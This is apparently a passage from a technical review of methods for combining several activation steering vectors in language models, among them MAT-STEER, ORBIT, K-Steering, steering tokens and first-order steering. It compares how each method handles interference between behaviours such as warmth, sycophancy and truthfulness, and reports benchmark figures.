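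The procedure also discards (0.6, 0), the part of the warmth vector that lies along the sycophancy vector. This loss does the most harm when an operator wants warmth without sycophancy. Subtracting the sycophancy vector and adding the reduced warmth vector gives (−1, 0.8), which has a component of only 0.04 along the original warmth vector.

The operator can instead keep both vectors and adjust their strengths, as in the earlier example with ten vectors. For a push of 1 towards each behaviour, both strengths are 0.625 and the sum has length 1.12. For a push of 1 towards warmth and −1 towards sycophancy, the strengths are 2.5 and −2.5 and the sum has length 2.24. Separating behaviours with overlapping vectors therefore uses more of the total strength that the model can tolerate than requesting them together.

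Ogasawara and colleagues use a related method that writes each activation as a combination of the steering vectors plus a remainder, then moves each coefficient to a target level. Changing one coefficient doesn't affect the others, so the order of the changes doesn't matter. The activation still moves along the original vectors, so the method keeps what they share. Unlike plain addition, it also accounts for how much of each vector the activation already contains.

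In Llama 2 7B Chat, the score for one behaviour varied as the strength of another changed. For pairs with overlaps of 0.62 to 0.87, this variation averaged 1.51 with plain addition and 0.83 with the full method. But setting the levels one after the other, without the new coefficients, gave 0.98 for the behaviour set first and 0.36 for the one set second, an average of 0.67. The improvement over plain addition therefore seems to come from setting the levels, while the new coefficients only spread the remaining interference evenly between the two behaviours.

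Much of the interference also remained. When they steered away from sycophancy and towards warmth, the model preferred the warm answer on 43% of questions with this method, compared with 30% with plain addition and 61.5% without steering. They suspect that some of their training examples show both traits, which no change of coordinates can correct.

### Using fewer vectors at a time

Crosstalk also falls if fewer vectors are active at once. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, introduced MAT-STEER, which gives each steering vector a gate that sets its strength separately at every token:

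$$h' = h + \sum_k g_k(h)\,v_k, \qquad g_k(h) = \sigma(w_k \cdot h + b_k)$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps each gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). The result is then rescaled to the activation's original length.

The gates reduce $M$, the number of vectors in the sum, without increasing how many the space can hold. They should therefore help most when behaviours matter at different tokens, such as when one word is offensive and another is false. They can help little when combining brevity with a formal tone, because both affect almost every word.

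MAT-STEER learns the vectors and gates together. Training moves the activations of undesirable answers towards those of desirable ones, and penalises unnecessary gate opening and overlap between vectors. On a truthfulness test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.8% without these penalties. Penalising open gates on undesirable answers added 2.9 points, while penalising overlap added only 0.6. This suggests that choosing where to steer matters more than orthogonality, although the overlap penalty would also add little if the vectors were already nearly orthogonal.

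The full method did better than prompts containing worked examples and than merged adapters, each trained for one attribute:

| Method | Truthfulness | Avoiding toxicity | Avoiding bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.9% | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| Prompt with examples | 55.3% | 51.3% | 56.5% |
| Merged adapters | 53.3% | 54.7% | 55.4% |
| MAT-STEER | 61.9% | 57.6% | 60.3% |

Each column comes from a separate dataset, so no answer had to satisfy all three aims. Nguyen and colleagues also steered written replies for up to five qualities, including helpfulness and coherence. A language model judged the steered replies better than replies from prompts with examples in an average of 68% of comparisons.

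Later tests were less favourable. Ogasawara and colleagues could not fully reproduce the experiment. Their unsteered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 89% on the toxicity test, although they used the same scoring code. Ghasemi and colleagues combined three traits at a time, from a list that included deception and humour, and had a language model score the replies from 0 to 10. The average score was 1.7 without steering, 1.8 with MAT-STEER and 2.0 with plain addition.

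The paper's own method, ORBIT, reached 3.5. It also steers only where needed, but requires no training. At each token, it checks which behaviours the activation opposes and sums their vectors, giving more weight to those it opposes more strongly. It then rotates the part of the activation that lies in the space of the steering vectors towards this sum and leaves the rest unchanged. ORBIT does this throughout the network and usually adds a small extra push, whereas plain addition acted at one layer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from steering only where needed.

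ORBIT's advantage was smaller for conversational tones. With five tones at once, it scored 4.9 and plain addition scored 4.6, but ORBIT's coherence was lower, at 82 out of 100 compared with 87. The unsteered model averaged 5.2 on sets of three tones, so it's unclear how much either method achieved with five.

A router selects steering vectors once for each prompt. *Mixture-of-Steering Vectors (MoSV)* uses one to reduce hallucination. It groups examples of hallucination into clusters, computes a vector for each cluster, and trains a small network to select the vectors for a new prompt. On 10,615 factual questions, accuracy rose from 19.7% without steering to 22.1% with eight clusters, while a single vector added only 0.3 points. Choosing vectors at random lowered accuracy to 17.4%, so the gain depended on the router. All the vectors are meant to reduce hallucination, so the experiment doesn't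 test whether a router can combine different behaviours in one reply.

### Adding vectors at different layers

An operator can also add each vector at a different layer, which requires no training, only a search for suitable layers and strengths. Van der Weij and colleagues found that this helped with five behaviours, but later experiments showed little benefit.

The effects can still meet downstream because the residual stream carries the first vector forward. Suppose $v_1$ enters at layer 10 and $v_2$ at layer 15. For small pushes, the total change just after the second addition is

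$$J v_1 + v_2$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how the layers in between pass on a small change, including the part of it that they leave alone. From then on, interference depends on how later layers respond to $Jv_1$ and $v_2$ together. Even if $v_1$ and $v_2$ are orthogonal, $Jv_1$ and $v_2$ may overlap. The two changes also share the same limit on total strength from layer 15 onwards.

### Following a classifier's gradient

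In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) replace fixed vectors with a method called K-Steering. They train a small neural network to recognise several behaviours from an activation and score each one. To steer, they calculate which change to the activation would raise the scores of the wanted behaviours and lower those of the unwanted ones, then take a step in that direction.

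If the classifier were linear, with a score of $w_k \cdot h$ for behaviour $k$, a step towards $n$ behaviours would be

$$h' = h + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_k w_k$$

This is just an average of fixed steering vectors. Any further benefit must come from the classifier's nonlinearity, which lets the step's direction depend on the activation.

In a blog post on early results, Luke, one of K-Steering's developers, reported how a separate classifier scored text steered toward several tones at once. With two tones, their average probability was about 0.3 after steering with averaged vectors and above 0.95 for most pairs after K-Steering. With three tones, the averages were about 0.2 for averaged vectors and 0.35 to 0.84 for K-Steering, and one tone sometimes almost vanished.

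However, this second classifier read activations, not text. K-Steering adjusts activations to shift a similar classifier's output, so its score on this one could rise without an equal change in the reply. To check this, Oozeer and colleagues had a language model judge the text in the 15 cases where K-Steering and averaged vectors differed most. The judge agreed with the classifier in ten. Tossing a coin for each case would produce at least ten agreements about 15% of the time.

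Ghasemi and colleagues found that K-Steering barely changed the model's traits. With three traits in Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 1.85, compared with 1.86 without steering and 2.21 for plain addition. But they trained a smaller classifier for fewer rounds and limited the steering strength to 32. Luke had found that text stayed coherent at strengths of about 50 in one model and 500 in another. The best strength depends on the set-up, but their limit may have been too low, especially in Qwen, where K-Steering changed neither the traits nor the coherence.

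### Steering tokens

Radevski and colleagues train an artificial token for each behaviour and place it after the user's prompt, instead of adding vectors to activations. During training, one copy of the model receives a written instruction, such as "Answer in French", and another receives the new token instead. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the token until the second copy's predictions match the first copy's.

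They then train one more token to represent "and", using pairs of behaviours. They keep the behaviour tokens fixed at this stage so that the "and" token has to learn something that applies to any pair. A penalty keeps the "and" token's vector from overlapping with those of the behaviour tokens.

The tokens occupy separate positions, as they do in a written prompt, so their vectors aren't added together at the input and the model can attend to each one separately. In VSA terms, this is closer to a list than to a bundle.

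The table shows how often Qwen3-8B satisfied every constraint in a reply. Plain addition of steering vectors almost always failed this test. The "held-out" columns include at least one behaviour that was absent when the "and" token was trained, such as German or title case:

| Method | Pairs | Held-out pairs | Triples | Held-out triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
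| Behaviour tokens without "and" | 81.3% | 62.1% | 59.6% | 33.2% |
| Behaviour tokens with "and" | 90.9% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 59.5% |
| Tokens and written instructions | 92.2% | 76.3% | 87.9% | 62.9% |
| Merged adapters | 81.5% | 44.8% | 58.4% | 17.6% |

Written instructions, which involve no training on combinations, also scored lower on the held-out combinations, so the lower scores don't necessarily show a failure to generalise. Some of these constraints are harder to satisfy together. For example, title case is awkward in German, which capitalises all its nouns. It is fairer to compare methods on the same set of combinations. The tokens beat written instructions by about five points on the held-out combinations and roughly tied with them on the others.

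Tokens alone beat written instructions on held-out triples in only four of the seven models, and in one of those four by only 0.1 points. Combining tokens with written instructions beat written instructions alone in all seven.

With four behaviours in Qwen3-14B, tokens alone fell behind written instructions, scoring 53.5% compared with 64.4%, and combining the two reached 67.5%. Accuracy differed by an average of 60 points between the best and worst token orders. The "and" token was trained to join only two behaviours, so it generalised to three much better than to four.

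### From weight changes to steering vectors

Merged adapters did far better than added steering vectors in this test, which raises the possibility of turning weight changes into better steering vectors. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, fine-tune a separate adapter for each behaviour and calculate how the activation at a chosen layer begins to change as they turn the adapter up from zero. If $s_k$ is the strength of adapter $k$, then for small strengths

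$$h(s) \approx h(0) + \sum_k s_k\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial s_k}$$

Each derivative depends on the text, so they average it over many prompts to get a fixed steering vector.

In a single linear layer with input $x$ and two adapters, the output is $(W + s_1\Delta W_1 + s_2\Delta W_2)\,x$, so the adapters' effects add exactly. The steering vector for the first adapter is $\Delta W_1 \bar{x}$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average input. Replacing the adapter with this fixed vector loses only the way its effect varies with the input. In a deeper network, the adapters also interact, and this approximation omits that interaction along with all other curvature. Kunda and colleagues prove that the size of the second derivatives limits the resulting error.

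HeRD-Merging reduces this error by adding a trained correction for every combination of adapters. Three behaviours need four corrections, but five need 26 and ten need 1,013, so the method becomes impractical for large sets.

They tested three small models on elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language, steering at a single layer. The table shows how often each requested behaviour appeared, averaged over the three behaviours:

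| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 24.5% | 31.6% | 26.2% |
| Best other steering method | 25.4% | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| First-order steering | 55.4% | 40.7% | 31.8% |
| First-order steering with corrections | 64.7% | 42.5% | 32.0% |

The method has a large lead only in Qwen. The averages are also weak evidence that it combines behaviours accurately, because they mix replies steered towards one behaviour with replies steered towards two or three. A method with better single vectors would score higher even if it combined them no better. The averages don't measure whether all the requested behaviours appear in the same reply, and there is no comparison with asking the model for bullet points or archaic language.

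The conversion loses much of the adapters' effect. Merging the adapters in the weights, with corrections, produced the requested behaviours 79.9% of the time on average, while steering with the corresponding vectors at every layer produced them about 50% of the time. Steering at every layer instead of one doesn't reliably recover the loss. It raised the rate in Qwen to 81.2% but lowered it to 35.4% in Mistral, where analogies almost disappeared.

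### The cost of a new combination

Plain addition needs no training and almost no computation. ORBIT adds a few projections at two points in every layer, K-Steering calculates a gradient through its classifier for every token, and steering tokens lengthen the prompt by one position each. The methods differ more in the work they require when an operator changes the set of behaviours:

| Method | Most behaviours combined | To add a behaviour | To combine known behaviours in a new way |
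|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients of Ogasawara and colleagues | 3 | compute a vector and its usable range | no training |
| ORBIT | 5 | compute its vectors | no training, but tune the optional push |
| MAT-STEER | 5 | retrain vectors and gates | retrain for the new set |
| K-Steering | 5 | retrain the classifier | no training, but tune the strength |
| Steering tokens | 4 | train one token | no training |
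| First-order steering | 3 | train an adapter | no training |
| First-order steering with corrections | 3 | train an adapter and new corrections | train any missing corrections |
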